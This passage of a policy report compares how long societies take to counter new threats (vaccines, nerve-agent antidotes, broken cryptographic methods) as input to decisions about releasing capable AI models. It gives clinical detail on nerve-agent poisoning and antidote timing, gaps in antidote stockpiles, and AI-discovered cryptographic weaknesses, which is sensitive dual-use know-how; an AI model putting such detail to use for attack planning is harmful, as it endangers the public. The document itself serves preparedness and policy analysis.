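| COVID-19 vaccines | Research on related coronaviruses | 11 January 2020, genome made public | Day 326 (UK, 2 December 2020) | Half the world had received a dose by about day 660 |
| H1N1 influenza vaccines | Licensed methods for seasonal vaccines | 15 April 2009, first US case identified | Day 153 (US, 15 September 2009) | About 27% of Americans by the following spring |
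| Ebola vaccine (Ervebo) | A candidate that had protected monkeys | 23 March 2014, West African outbreak announced | Day 2,059 (EU, 11 November 2019) | Efficacy trial in Guinea after about a year |
| Mpox vaccine (MVA-BN) | A vaccine licensed in the US in 2019 | 14 August 2024, international emergency declared | Before day 0 | First dose in the DRC on day 52 |
| Anthrax antitoxin (raxibacumab) | Antibiotics and a vaccine, but no licensed antitoxin | 4 October 2001, first case of the letter attacks confirmed | Day 4,089 (US, 14 December 2012) | US stockpile received doses from 2009 |
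| Bundibugyo vaccines | Platforms, but no advanced candidate | 15 May 2026, outbreak declared | None by day 199 | Trial participants only |

The COVID-19 entry gives the first authorisation based on a large efficacy trial. Russia registered a vaccine on day 213, before its own large trial had started. Authorising a vaccine without waiting for large-trial results would therefore have saved nearly four months, but governments would have had to vaccinate millions of people without knowing whether it worked.

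Human trials and review took up more than 80% of the 342 days between the publication of the virus's genome and the authorisation of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Scientists at the company and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design on 13 January 2020, two days after the genome became public. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later. Trials and review took another 277 days, until the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Scientists could finish the design in two days only because researchers had already spent years working out how to present the relevant protein of earlier coronaviruses to the immune system.

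Authorisation came roughly halfway through the time it took to reach wide protection. It took about another 334 days for half the world's people to receive one dose, which gave less protection than the full course. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates from officially reported deaths that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. Countries benefited very unevenly. By the end of 2021, more than 90 countries had missed the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of their people, according to *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024).

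Influenza vaccines are developed faster because regulators treat a new strain as a change to a familiar product and don't require a full efficacy trial. Even so, most doses of the 2009 US vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. Vaccination began on 5 October, and the wave peaked at the end of that month.

An Ebola vaccine had protected monkeys in 2005, but nobody tested whether it protected people until the West African epidemic. Researchers in Guinea reported strong protection in July 2015, and the first licence came more than four years later. But health workers began using unlicensed doses against new outbreaks in 2018, so a licence date can overstate how long people at risk go without a vaccine.

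The mpox figure of 52 days, by contrast, understates the delay, because cases in the DRC had been rising since 2023 and a suitable vaccine had been on the US market since 2019. Science and trials account for almost none of that delay. African countries lacked doses, money and regulatory clearance, which are closer to the problems of installing a software patch than of writing one.

Raxibacumab took eleven years to be approved, even with a government buyer waiting for it. The US put it in its stockpile about three years before the FDA approved it, so here too the drug was available before approval.

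### Countermeasures that never arrived

Scientists isolated HIV in 1983, and in 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing within about two years, but there is still no vaccine. The virus changes quickly inside each patient and hides its genes in the patient's own cells, and almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy. The best result from a large trial, in Thailand in 2009, was about 31% protection. Later trials of other candidates failed, including Mosaico, which its organisers stopped in January 2023.

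Drugs have done much of what HIV vaccines have failed to do. The first HIV drug reached the US market in 1987, and combinations of drugs made the infection survivable from 1996. But remediation is still incomplete more than forty years after scientists identified the virus. The United Nations' HIV programme estimated that 40.8 million people were living with HIV in 2024 and 31.6 million were receiving treatment, which left about 9 million without it.

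Other vaccines are missing because companies can't expect many sales between outbreaks. Bundibugyo virus had caused only two outbreaks before 2026, so developers concentrated on Zaire virus. CEPI's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* attributes this to the market, not to a lack of knowledge or technology. CEPI has an interest in that explanation because it funds vaccines that the market neglects, but two Bundibugyo candidates did reach human trials within eleven weeks once someone funded them. Vaccines against MERS, a coronavirus disease identified in 2012, and Lassa fever, identified in 1969, were only moving into Phase 2 trials in 2025, according to IPPS.

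A developer deciding whether to release an AI model should consider why a vaccine is missing. If nobody has paid for it, governments could shorten the remediation time by funding it before the model comes out. Money alone has not produced an HIV vaccine, so a short delay would not help in a case like that.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI proposed cutting the time to a new vaccine to 100 days, and the G7 and G20 backed the idea. The 100 Days Mission aims for the world to have, within 100 days of recognising a threat, an accurate rapid test, a first treatment with emergency authorisation, and a vaccine that has emergency authorisation and is ready for production at scale.

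Remediation would take longer than 100 days even if this goal were met. The 100 days start when authorities recognise the threat, which in the DRC may have been months after the first infection. They end when production can begin in earnest, before most people have had a dose. For COVID-19, vaccines took more than 300 days after authorisation to reach half the world's population.

Trials also make the 100-day target hard to meet. In October 2020 the FDA asked developers of COVID-19 vaccines for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, so dosing and follow-up alone would take about 80 days, not counting the time to design and make the vaccine, recruit volunteers and review the results. A vaccine can meet the target only if regulators accept less evidence from the new product and rely more on what researchers learned earlier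 about its platform. One way to do this is to find a *correlate of protection*, a measurable immune response that predicts whether a person is protected from the disease. Researchers could then measure antibodies in a few hundred people instead of waiting for thousands to be exposed.

Barnsley and colleagues estimated the effect that a COVID-19 vaccine developed in 100 days would have had. They fitted a model of the epidemic to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. Then they ran it again with vaccination in every country starting 232 days earlier than it did, so that the first campaign began on 20 April 2020. They kept each country's actual pace of vaccination and restrictions on daily life.

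In this scenario, 8.33 million fewer people died by the end of 2021 (95% range 7.70 to 8.68 million), an average of about 36,000 deaths for each of the 232 days of delay. Lower-middle-income countries accounted for 4.80 million of the lives saved, but the poorest countries for only 0.26 million, partly because an earlier start helps little where vaccination is slow. When the researchers also assumed no supply shortages and stronger health systems, the total rose to 11.01 million. If governments had used the earlier vaccine to lift restrictions sooner, the number of lives saved would have fallen to 5.76 million, but there would have been 12,600 fewer days of restrictions, summed over all countries.

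CEPI helped to fund the study, though the authors state that funders had no role in it. The more important reservation is that the model assumes a vaccine as good as the real ones is available on day 100, with no failed candidates and no time set aside for a large trial. The 8.33 million therefore estimates the benefit of meeting the target, not what the Mission will achieve. The narrow range reflects uncertainty about the epidemic but leaves out the chance that no vaccine works.

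Some plans aim to have a vaccine ready in under 100 days by starting work before the virus appears. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* models a vaccine against the whole group of coronaviruses that includes the COVID-19 virus. Countries would stockpile enough for 40, 60 or 80% of eligible people and give it out while developers made a vaccine matched to the new virus.

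IPPS's latest implementation report, published in January 2026, says the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Tests routinely miss it. Only three vaccine candidates for the priority diseases had moved up a trial phase since the previous scorecard. Research funding for priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year, excluding two diseases newly added to the list. That fall came before the much larger US cuts of 2025.

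Four months later the Bundibugyo outbreak tested the Mission. At day 100 there was no licensed vaccine, no approved treatment and no test that a health worker could truly use at the bedside, according to IPPS's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak the world moved fast*. Lurie and Kelland still call the goal "within reach", and the early steps support them, since design, manufacture and the first human trials together took less than 100 days. But by late November the first vaccine made for this virus had only just begun the trial that will show whether it works. CEPI said in August that late-stage trials would be delayed without another $128 million in emergency funding. Ebola was a relatively favourable case, because scientists knew the virus and already had a successful vaccine against its relative.

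### The cancelled US mRNA projects

In August 2025 the US Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for countermeasures against attacks and pandemics, ended 22 mRNA projects. They included an inhaled powder vaccine and a related treatment for influenza. IPPS reports a listed value of $500 million, which it describes as probably the most the contracts could have paid. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and said the money would go to safer and broader kinds of vaccine, including ones made from whole viruses.

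Kennedy had a point about infection, since protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months. But protection against severe illness and death lasted considerably longer, and preventing deaths matters most in an emergency. Whole-virus vaccines are also slower to start making, because a manufacturer usually has to obtain and grow the virus first, whereas work on an mRNA vaccine can start from the genetic sequence. Growing a dangerous new pathogen also requires high-security facilities that few manufacturers have.

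Other programmes the US government closed that year included Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines, and a group of antiviral research centres worth about $577 million. IPPS considers the steep fall in drug funding a critical weakness. Few antivirals had been advancing through trials even before the centres closed. The government had been the largest funder of platforms for tests, treatments and vaccines, and other funders have replaced only part of its money.

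Work on mRNA continued elsewhere. In December 2025, CEPI agreed to help pay for the final trial of Moderna's vaccine against H5 bird influenza, after the US cancelled its own contract. CEPI also paid for Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine, and the first volunteer received it in Canada on 3 August 2026 (CEPI's *Ebola Bundibugyo*). Doses had reached the DRC by the end of November. Although the US government ended the 22 projects, its State Department now backs CEPI's Bundibugyo programme, which includes the mRNA vaccine.

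The DRC still had access to a fast vaccine platform after the cancellation, and Oxford's vaccine, which isn't mRNA, entered the efficacy trial first. The loss would probably matter more in an influenza pandemic, where the alternative is often a vaccine that manufacturers grow in eggs over several months, though this hasn't been tested in a real pandemic.

### Whether AI will close the gap

AI is making biological design faster, but design can be a small part of developing a countermeasure. In the fastest case on record, it took two of the 342 days, so even an AI that made design instant would have saved only those two days. IPPS describes AI as cutting the development of countermeasures "from years to months". If that were true of the whole process, the models that increase the danger might also provide the countermeasures.

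Drug development shows the same imbalance over a longer period. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and chose the molecule after about 18 months. Human testing began in 2021. On 9 September 2026 the company announced the first dose in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if all goes well, which would bring testing and review to eight or nine years. A vaccine for an epidemic would move much faster than a drug for a slowly progressing disease like lung scarring, but more because of urgency, money and large numbers of cases than because of AI.

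Some of the waiting in a vaccine trial is biological. The body takes a week or more to respond to a vaccine, a second dose often has to come weeks after the first, and some side effects appear late. AI cannot speed up these processes, but it could make some of the waiting unnecessary. IPPS reports that the Ellison Institute and the University of Oxford are using AI to look for correlates of protection, which are immune responses that predict whether a person is protected, in studies where volunteers agree to be infected. If regulators came to trust these predictions, they might authorise a vaccine without a full efficacy trial, but they would first need evidence from real outbreaks that the predictions hold.

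AI can help soonest where regulators already accept a short approval route. Experts choose the strains for each season's influenza vaccine months in advance. In a retrospective comparison, VaxSeer, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chose better strains than the World Health Organization in nine of ten seasons. Regulators already know how to approve an influenza vaccine with a new strain. AI can also help researchers prepare vaccine designs for whole virus families before an outbreak, and CEPI hopes to use its own AI platform for this.

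AI might help most against diseases like HIV, where design is the obstacle. A successful AI design could end a wait of more than forty years, even if its trials took another five. But nobody can predict when such a design will arrive, so a developer can't use it to set a date when a dangerous model would become safe to release. Similar tools could also help an attacker. IPPS cites an assessment in which almost one in four of the most advanced biological AI tools raised immediate concerns about misuse.

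### Mirror bacteria

Scientists doubt that countermeasures would be enough against mirror bacteria, a hypothetical threat that nobody has created, even with plenty of warning. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite ones.

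*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., *Science*, 2024) warned that mirror bacteria could evade much of the immune system. Immune defences recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and a mirrored molecule often doesn't fit. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably fail against them for the same reason. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them.

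Some drugs have no handedness and might still work against mirror bacteria, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. These drugs could save patients treated in time. They would do little for wild animals, forests and crops, because nobody can treat a whole ecosystem with antibiotics. The bacteria could also keep reinfecting people from the soil. The authors doubted that countermeasures would be enough and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed they were safe.

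How well a mirror bacterium could feed itself in nature is uncertain, because much of its food would have the wrong handedness. The authors also thought that making one was probably at least a decade away. AI has since sped up a good deal of biology, so that estimate may be too long. If they are right about the danger, even delaying the release of a capable model by years might not give defenders enough time to prepare a cure.

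## Chemistry: antidotes, decontamination and the minutes after exposure

An antidote that arrives a day after a poisoning may save nobody, because the people who were going to die are already dead. Vaccines allow more time, since one that arrives a year into an epidemic can still protect people the virus has not reached. Doctors have had treatments for several of the worst poisons for at least 50 years, yet people still die of those poisons a few miles from hospitals that stock the treatments.

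### The course of a chemical attack

A fast-acting poison such as the nerve agent sarin makes people ill within minutes of inhaling it, while a poison absorbed through the skin may take hours. The amount released limits the damage, because a poison is used up or diluted and doesn't multiply in its victims as a virus does. An attacker who wants more victims needs another batch. The total harm from one attack therefore rises steeply for a few hours and then levels off, and any further harm depends on how many more attacks there are.

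However, victims can carry poison on their skin and clothes and injure the people who help them, although the amount shrinks with each transfer. Some poisons also stay dangerous for months on a surface or in a container and can injure someone long after the attack seemed to be over.

### How doctors treat nerve-agent poisoning

Nerve agents are organophosphates, a chemical family that also includes many insecticides. Nerves signal muscles and glands by releasing acetylcholine, which the enzyme acetylcholinesterase clears away after each signal. *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) explains that a nerve agent blocks the enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up and overstimulates the nerves. The victim's pupils shrink, the airways fill with fluid, and the muscles twitch and then fail. The heart slows, and the part of the brain that controls breathing may shut down.

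Doctors use three kinds of drug. Atropine blocks the receptors through which acetylcholine acts on the glands, airways and heart, so it dries up the fluid, opens the airways and speeds up the heart. It works against every organophosphate because it acts on the body and not on the poison. However, it leaves the enzyme blocked and has no effect on the separate receptors that control the breathing muscles. A patient needs an oxime to treat those muscles, because it pulls the poison off the enzyme so that the enzyme can work again. *Organophosphorus compounds and oximes* (Worek, Thiermann and Wille, 2020) reviews the evidence on oximes. The most widely used is pralidoxime, which can't cross from the blood into the brain, according to *Toxic chemical weapons of assassination and warfare*. Atropine and an oxime do not control the seizures that nerve agents cause, as *Efficacy of antidotes (midazolam,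 atropine and HI-6)* notes, so doctors add an anticonvulsant such as diazepam or midazolam.

Responders also have to stop more poison getting in. They put on protective equipment, move victims away from the site, take off their clothes and wash them. *Seizure and Status Epilepticus in Human Organophosphate Poisoning* recommends extensive showers, or only rinsing the eyes if exposure was minimal and symptoms are minor. Washing stays useful for longer when the poison enters slowly. Worek and colleagues describe an experiment in which the nerve agent VX, applied to the skin of pigs, rose in the blood for about two hours and then stayed high for at least five more. In guinea pigs, one large dose of an oxime restored some of the enzyme, but the benefit faded as the drug left the body, because poison remained in the blood. A patient poisoned this way may need treatment for days.

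An oxime can free the enzyme only for a limited time after a nerve agent binds to it, because a second reaction, called *ageing*, slowly strips away part of the agent's structure. The remainder binds so firmly that no available oxime can remove it. The table gives published half-times (the time in which half of the blocked enzyme ages) and the share of enzyme that an oxime could still in principle rescue if ageing continues at a steady rate.

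| Agent | Ageing half-time | Not yet aged after 10 minutes | Not yet aged after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soman (Worek and colleagues) | About 2 minutes | 3% | None |
| Soman (Charejoo and colleagues) | 5–8 minutes | 25–42% | None |
| VX (Charejoo and colleagues) | About 24 hours | Over 99% | 50% |
| VR, a Russian relative of VX (Worek and colleagues) | Almost 140 hours | Over 99% | 89% |

*A complete, evidence-based review on novichok poisoning* (Charejoo, Arabfard and colleagues, 2023) gives the longer figure for soman. The disagreement matters to an ambulance crew that arrives after ten minutes, because an oxime would be nearly useless if the shorter figure is right and of some use if the longer one is. It makes no difference to a hospital that receives the patient after an hour. With VX, the hospital still has a day or two.

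A patient can survive even after the enzyme has aged if a ventilator keeps them breathing for the weeks the body needs to make new enzyme. Atropine and intensive care can therefore save people whom an oxime can't. The overall benefit of oximes in people is uncertain. Most of the human evidence comes from pesticide poisoning, which killed an estimated 110,000 people in 2017, nearly all by suicide. Some clinical reviews have found no benefit from oximes, or even possible harm. Worek and colleagues suspect that many of those patients had swallowed enormous doses of pesticide, or received the oxime too late or in the wrong amount. They have no doubt that atropine and an oxime can save lives after a nerve-agent attack if given quickly, but a trial to measure the effect would be unethical.

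### Seventy years of antidote development

British and American researchers discovered pralidoxime in 1955, and doctors were using it within a few years. Regulators in many countries licensed it although they knew little about its toxicity or the right dose. Worek and colleagues find it hard to imagine that regulators would license it on the same data today.

Chemists have made thousands of oximes since then, but only five have reached clinical use or late-stage development, and all five date from between 1955 and 1968. The last was HI-6, which many specialists see as a replacement for pralidoxime. When Worek and colleagues published their review in 2020, several European countries and Canada had still not finished an autoinjector for HI-6, a spring-loaded syringe that soldiers can use on themselves through their clothing, after starting work more than twenty years earlier. An American autoinjector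 for another oxime, MMB-4, was also unfinished after more than a decade.

Anticonvulsants also took a long time to reach the field. Diazepam went on sale in the United States in 1963, but the FDA approved a diazepam autoinjector for nerve-agent seizures only in 1990. Midazolam acts faster than diazepam when injected into muscle, but the FDA did not approve an autoinjector for it until 2022, about 37 years after first approving the drug.

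These delays are partly due to trials, because researchers can't poison volunteers to see whether a drug works. The FDA's Animal Rule, issued in May 2002, was meant to solve this by accepting evidence from animals instead, and the US government spent heavily on countermeasures in the years that followed. Aebersold (2011), in *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*, found that the FDA had approved only two drugs under the rule in its first nine years, both for chemical poisons. Soldiers take pyridostigmine before possible exposure to soman, and doctors give hydroxocobalamin for cyanide. Neither was a new molecule. Doctors had prescribed pyridostigmine for decades for a muscle disease, and hydroxocobalamin is a form of vitamin B12. The rule had usefully allowed the FDA to approve familiar drugs for a new purpose, but it had not brought in better ones.

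The market for oximes is also too small to interest drug companies. Armies paid for most of the research but buy few doses. There are far more pesticide victims, but most live in countries that can't pay much. Worek and colleagues concluded in 2020 that none of the newer compounds looked ready for advanced development, and the published data on even the most promising ones were incomplete. AI could help by finding an oxime that works against every agent and reaches the brain, but, as with vaccines, somebody would still have to pay for testing and manufacture.

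Some current work focuses on the supply of existing drugs. CPM Military Medicine's *Untersuchungen* (2026) describes a plan by the German armed forces to manufacture their own autoinjectors, using a common platform, to avoid shortages.

Naloxone, the antidote to opioids such as heroin and fentanyl, has few of these problems. It displaces the drug from its receptors and can restore breathing within minutes. The FDA approved it in 1971, it is safe enough for bystanders to give, and Americans have been able to buy a nasal spray without a prescription since 2023. Tens of thousands of Americans still die of opioid overdoses every year, many of them with nobody nearby who has the spray. Rescuers also have to know what they are treating. In October 2002 Russian forces used a gas containing fentanyl-like drugs to end a siege at a Moscow theatre, and more than 120 hostages died. The authorities had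 not told rescue crews what the gas was, and many hostages went without prompt treatment.

### Tokyo, 1995

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five subway trains during the Tokyo rush hour. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, counts 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured, 980 moderately affected and more than 5,000 who sought medical help. Later counts give 14 deaths, partly because one survivor died of her injuries in 2020.

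These figures imply that only about one in five of those who sought help had moderate or severe poisoning. Hospitals had to find those thousand or so people among thousands of others who were frightened or mildly ill, at first without knowing what the poison was. Emergency calls began shortly after eight in the morning, and police did not announce that the poison was sarin until about eleven. By then the most severely poisoned had either been treated based on their symptoms or died.

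Japan had some experience with sarin. The same group had released it in the city of Matsumoto nine months earlier, affecting about 600 people and killing seven, according to *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data*. But Tokyo's hospitals had no routine for stripping and washing large numbers of patients before letting them in. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* describes a woman who gave a victim cardiopulmonary resuscitation at the scene and was in cardiac arrest herself when she reached hospital. *Vulnerability of populations and the urban health care systems* reports that 23% of healthcare workers fell ill. That figure covers only one hospital, St Luke's, not the whole city, and is based on staff reporting their own symptoms, which were mostly mild. It does show that a hospital can start to lose staff just as patients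 arrive.

Atropine and pralidoxime both work against sarin, so a new antidote would have made little difference in the 1995 Tokyo attack. Identifying the agent sooner and showering patients at the hospital door would have helped more, and both were possible with the technology of the time.

### Salisbury and Amesbury, 2018

Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, England, on the afternoon of 4 March 2018. They had been poisoned with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Experts told the Hughes inquiry that Novichoks probably block the enzyme irreversibly, in which case an oxime would have little effect.

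The first police officer reached the bench about three minutes after receiving the call, and paramedics soon followed. They had no way of knowing the cause. The Skripals had pinpoint pupils, a sign of opioid overdose, and overdoses were common in that part of the city, so a paramedic gave Sergei Skripal naloxone. It had no visible effect. A colleague tried to give him more, but a bag had spilled, and he was injected with atropine from the wrong vial. Hughes thinks the mistake may have helped.

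That evening police officers and an intensive-care doctor looked up Skripal's name online and learned that he had been convicted of treason in Russia. By Monday the doctors were considering a nerve agent. The test showing that an enzyme was blocked came back at about four on Tuesday morning, a day and a half after the collapse. Even if the agent had been VX, which leaves the blocked enzyme treatable for longer because it ages slowly, an oxime could no longer have reactivated about two thirds of it by then.

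Both Skripals survived. Yulia spent 36 days in hospital and Sergei 73. Hughes is clear that they would have died without the very high standard of care. They were also lucky to fall ill in Salisbury, whose hospital would treat staff from Porton Down, the government's chemical-defence laboratory a few miles away, and so already held plenty of atropine and pralidoxime. Some of the hospital's senior doctors had treated farmers for pesticide poisoning, and Porton Down ran tests and gave advice throughout. Few hospitals have a nerve-agent laboratory nearby, so Salisbury is a poor guide to what would happen in an average city.

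The poison also injured people who came to investigate. Nick Bailey, a detective who searched the Skripals' house in a protective suit, goggles and gloves, spent about 16 days in intensive care. A constable who stayed outside lent the search team his torch and body camera, and within about 15 minutes of taking them back he had a twitching, painful eye and a pinpoint pupil.

On 30 June, 118 days after the first attack, Dawn Sturgess and her partner Charlie Rowley fell ill in Amesbury, seven miles away. A perfume bottle in Rowley's flat contained Novichok, very probably from the same batch. Rowley called an ambulance for Sturgess at 10:14, and at 10:22 he reported that she had stopped breathing. The first paramedic arrived about a minute later, about nine minutes after his first call, which is fast by most standards. The medical experts agreed that nobody could have saved her even then, because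 her brain had gone too long without oxygen.

Rowley collapsed that evening. A friend called an ambulance at 18:42, and paramedics arrived within about five minutes. They were based in Salisbury and knew about the Skripals, and they noticed that Rowley was sweating and drooling more than an overdose would explain. They put on protective clothing and gave him atropine, partly from a DuoDote, an autoinjector that also contains pralidoxime. An expert in ambulance care told the inquiry that this may have contributed significantly to saving his life. He left hospital after three weeks.

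The paramedics don't account for the whole difference between the two, since Rowley was still breathing when they arrived and may well have had a smaller dose. But his treatment that evening was much closer to ideal than Sergei Skripal's had been in March, even though the drugs were the same, because the crew had learned what to look for.

The police officers at the flat were sure it was a drugs case and overrode the paramedics' warnings. At the hospital, a doctor advising on the case accepted the same explanation and did not ask what Rowley had been given, so he didn't know that atropine might be hiding the signs of nerve-agent poisoning. Another doctor had doubts and looked for two bedside enzyme tests that the hospital had received in March. He found one, which showed that Sturgess's enzyme was blocked. Health officials sent emergency departments new guidance that July in a *Briefing note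 for Emergency Departments* (2018). Ambulance crews have since had extra training, according to Bevan Brittan's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry final report published*.

Haslam, Russell and colleagues (2022) count five critically ill patients across the two incidents, of whom only Sturgess died. The clean-up took far longer than the treatment. FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, reports that declaring all the sites in Salisbury safe took nearly a year and about £12 million. A poison that lasts can expose people for months, even though each victim has only minutes to be treated. The bottle in Amesbury poisoned two people while specialists were still decontaminating Salisbury.

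### Stocks, and how close they are

*Seizure and Status Epilepticus in Human Organophosphate Poisoning* cites recommended atropine totals of up to 75 milligrams for one severely poisoned patient, spread over as much as three days. That would take more than 35 autoinjectors, which hold about 2 milligrams each. *Toxic chemical weapons of assassination and warfare* warns that a large number of victims could quickly exhaust a hospital's atropine and pralidoxime, and advises doctors to use expired stock if they have nothing else.

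Atropine is in short supply even without an attack. McGovern (2026), in *Why 5 Injectable Drugs Have Been in Shortage*, lists it among five injectable medicines that have each been in shortage for more than ten years, because prices are low and key starting materials come from a single country. Ending the shortage requires no new discovery, but someone would have to pay more for the drug, and for the past decade nobody has paid enough.

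The US government stores nerve-agent antidotes at more than 1,300 sites under a programme called CHEMPACK, and officials say that over 90% of Americans live within an hour of one. An hour is soon enough to restock a hospital or treat a slow poison such as VX. It would have been far too long for Sturgess, and an oxime would reach a soman victim only after nearly all the enzyme had aged. Autoinjectors in ambulances reach people sooner, if the crew suspects a nerve agent.

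Remediation time for chemical weapons therefore has to be defined by something measurable before an attack, such as the share of the population that could get the right treatment within, say, ten minutes from someone who recognises the symptoms and has protective clothing. Remediation is faster than any software patch where that share is high, but where it is low, most victims won't get treatment in time for it to help. Governments can also make attacks rarer, for instance by adding chemicals to international control lists, but that doesn't help people who have already been exposed.

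A developer that holds back a model with dangerous chemical knowledge could give governments time to raise that share. Training ambulance crews and handing out autoinjectors takes months, while a new vaccine takes years, so even a short delay could in principle allow a real improvement. The delay would achieve nothing if governments carried on as before, and the long shortage of atropine is a reason to ask for a funded plan before counting on any improvement.

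## Slow fixes in software and fast fixes in biology and chemistry

Mythos Preview found a flaw in the wolfSSL library that would have let an attacker pose as somebody's bank. A mathematical weakness in the methods that banks use to prove their identity online would let an attacker do the same. The wolfSSL flaw was a programming error, so the library's maintainers could fix it by correcting the code. When the method itself is broken, even a program that carries it out perfectly is insecure, so everyone who relies on the method has to replace it, which takes years. A developer who assigns one remediation time to all software will therefore be badly wrong about at least one of these weaknesses.

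### Replacing a cryptographic method

Most websites still prove their identity with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Both methods rely on mathematical problems that experts believe no ordinary computer can solve in a useful time. A large quantum computer could solve them, so governments began planning a move to other methods, called post-quantum cryptography, long before AI models were good at codebreaking.

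The first step is to agree on a new method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for proposals in December 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, after experts had spent years trying to break the candidates. Software makers then have to add the new method to browsers, servers and apps, and a connection can use it only if both ends support it. Websites also need new certificates.

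Hardware takes longer to fix. Many devices use a key built into a chip to check that an update is genuine. NSA (2026) warned in its 2 December advisory that such checks may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, so some owners will have to replace the device. An attacker who can forge the signature on an update can also use the update system to get into the device, and the owner can then no longer trust that system to deliver a fix.

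No fix can protect data that somebody has already copied. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can read it once they have the means. If a spy copies an embassy's messages in 2026, a new system the embassy installs in 2030 will not protect them.

The retirement of SHA-1 shows how long such a change can take. SHA-1 computes a short fingerprint of a file, and many digital signatures relied on it. In 2005 researchers in China showed that producing two files with the same fingerprint would take far less work than it should. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, about twelve years later. The next month, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first such pair of files. NIST has given US agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1 altogether.

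Governments want a faster move to post-quantum encryption. A 2026 executive order brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The British and European dates below come from guidance that authorities there issued in 2025.

| Who has to act | What they have to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
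| Buyers for US national security systems | Use quantum-resistant methods in new purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Move its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Complete the move | 2030 |
| EU member states | Move high-risk uses, then as many others as feasible | 2030, then 2035 |
| UK organisations | Move the highest-priority systems, then all the rest | 2031, then 2035 |

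Large organisations often miss targets like these, but the spread is still informative. Two young companies that control most of their own software expect to finish in months, while a government with decades of old equipment allows itself years for the same change.

### HAWK, a method that nobody had deployed

Replacing a broken method is easy if nobody uses it yet. HAWK, a candidate for a further NIST standard for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

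The model found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of roughly 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the original security by doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK would then have lost much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July.

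HAWK was withdrawn one day after the attack was published, but Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June, so remediation took at least four weeks. That was still very fast, because there were no certificates to reissue or devices to replace, and nobody had relied on HAWK to protect secrets.

In May, NIST (2026) expected this evaluation round to last about two more years. If the model had found the same symmetry several years after HAWK became a standard, phones and bank cards might already have depended on it. The attack would have been no harder to discover, but the repair would have taken years. For this reason, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is already choosing new methods and can drop the weak ones before it depends on them.

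### The restricted findings of December 2026

Four months later, AI companies had found weaknesses in methods that people do use. In its advisory, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, partly because of what the companies had disclosed to the government. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

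They did not name the methods. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks and other reactions, including that of British officials, who confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat.

Some early coverage confused these findings with papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's new standards. Otto, for example, linked the NSA's warning to those papers. The companies say the secret weaknesses are unrelated. The lattice papers still matter because they concern the methods everyone is moving to. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, points out that the published attack would need a quantum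 computer of astronomical size, but Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. Organisations may have to change methods again, so the NSA advises them to buy equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms.

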